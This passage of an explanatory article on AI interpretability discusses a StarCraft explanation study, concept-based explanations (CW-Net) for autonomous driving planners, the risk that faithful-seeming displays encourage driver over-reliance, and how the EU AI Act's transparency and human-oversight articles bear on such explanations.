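Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8, so the people without explanations had learned little that helped them predict the agent. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the mean scores were 10.90 with the shorter causal explanation (about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight) and 8.47 with none (about 4.2). The improvement was statistically significant, but even the best group was wrong or unsure in almost a third of cases.

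Participants also rated how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. Average ratings were higher with causal explanations, but not significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may require more interaction, or that their agent may have been an untrustworthy player.

If the agent was a poor player, unchanged trust was the right response, and higher ratings would have been a sign that the explanations had done harm. The study can't settle whether participants' trust was appropriate because they never had to choose between relying on the agent and doing something else. With 30 people in each condition, it could also have missed a modest effect. The results do show that trust questionnaires and prediction tests are poor substitutes for each other.

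People's sense of their own understanding was also a poor guide to how well they could predict the agent. Participants rated the shorter causal explanations significantly higher than the lists of variables for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly, even though they had become better at predicting the agent. Researchers who had asked only about understanding might have concluded that the explanations failed.

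The StarCraft explanations came from a separate model of how actions affect the game, not from the agent's activations. In the researchers' computer tests, that model predicted this agent's next action about 95% of the time. People can thus get better at predicting an agent from an explanation that was never read from its network. Similarly, the better predictions in the CW-Net studies are evidence that the explanations are useful, but they cannot establish that the explanations are faithful.

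### When a correct reading encourages a wrong belief

A more accurate mapping network can make over-reliance worse. In a hypothetical version of the cyclist test, the planner receives information about cyclists and represents them clearly, but gives them no weight when it chooses a path. A mapping network correctly reads "close to cyclist", the backup system brakes, and the driver sees the concept appear just before the car stops. The accurate readings confirm the driver's mistaken belief that the planner stopped for the cyclist.

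CW-Net would not entirely prevent this. Its final layer can give a concept a weight near zero, so a concept can score high without influencing the choice. A safer display would show how much each concept changed the ranking of the possible paths, instead of just listing the concepts present. In the imagined test, it would show that the cyclist had no effect on the ranking.

False alarms may instead teach the driver to ignore a rare concept before it matters, if most reports of it are wrong. This can happen even with an accurate mapping network. An experiment that lasts a few minutes will miss this effect, as well as the slow growth of confidence over months of uneventful driving. Most of the evidence here comes from short studies whose participants knew that the explanations were being studied.

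Explanations also take time to read. According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of situations. Drivers needed time to interpret its probabilities, and the researchers warn that a display for everyday use must not distract them. At 50 km/h, a driver who looks at the display for two seconds travels about 28 metres without watching the road. Engineers who review a recording later don't have this problem, so the strongest practical case for concept explanations may be in testing and repair, where people have time to check them against other evidence.

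To find out whether a display also helps the driver, researchers would have to let people take over from a car that sometimes fails. Some failures would have to occur while the display looks normal, because those are the cases in which an over-reliant driver does worse than one with no explanation.

### Explanations as legal justification

Rodrigues and colleagues also want explanations that can serve as legal justifications when someone asks for them. Tomov expects regulators' requests for transparency to make tools like CW-Net more important, and suggests that such tools could eventually be required.

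For AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 13 calls for enough transparency that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. It also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither article prescribes mapping networks or any other method of reading a network's activations, and the Act leaves most requirements for ordinary road vehicles to separate vehicle legislation.

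A persuasive display could fail to meet the standard set by the wording on automation bias. A company that adds one to its robots would have more to present in court, but might also make its operators less watchful.

A court can also accept a justification that hides a defect. In the cyclist test, a sound rule and a true fact would justify the stop. An investigator who accepted this justification as the planner's reason would have cleared a planner that was about to hit the cyclist. To assign responsibility for a later collision, she would need records of the planner's inputs, the path it ranked highest and which system applied the brakes.
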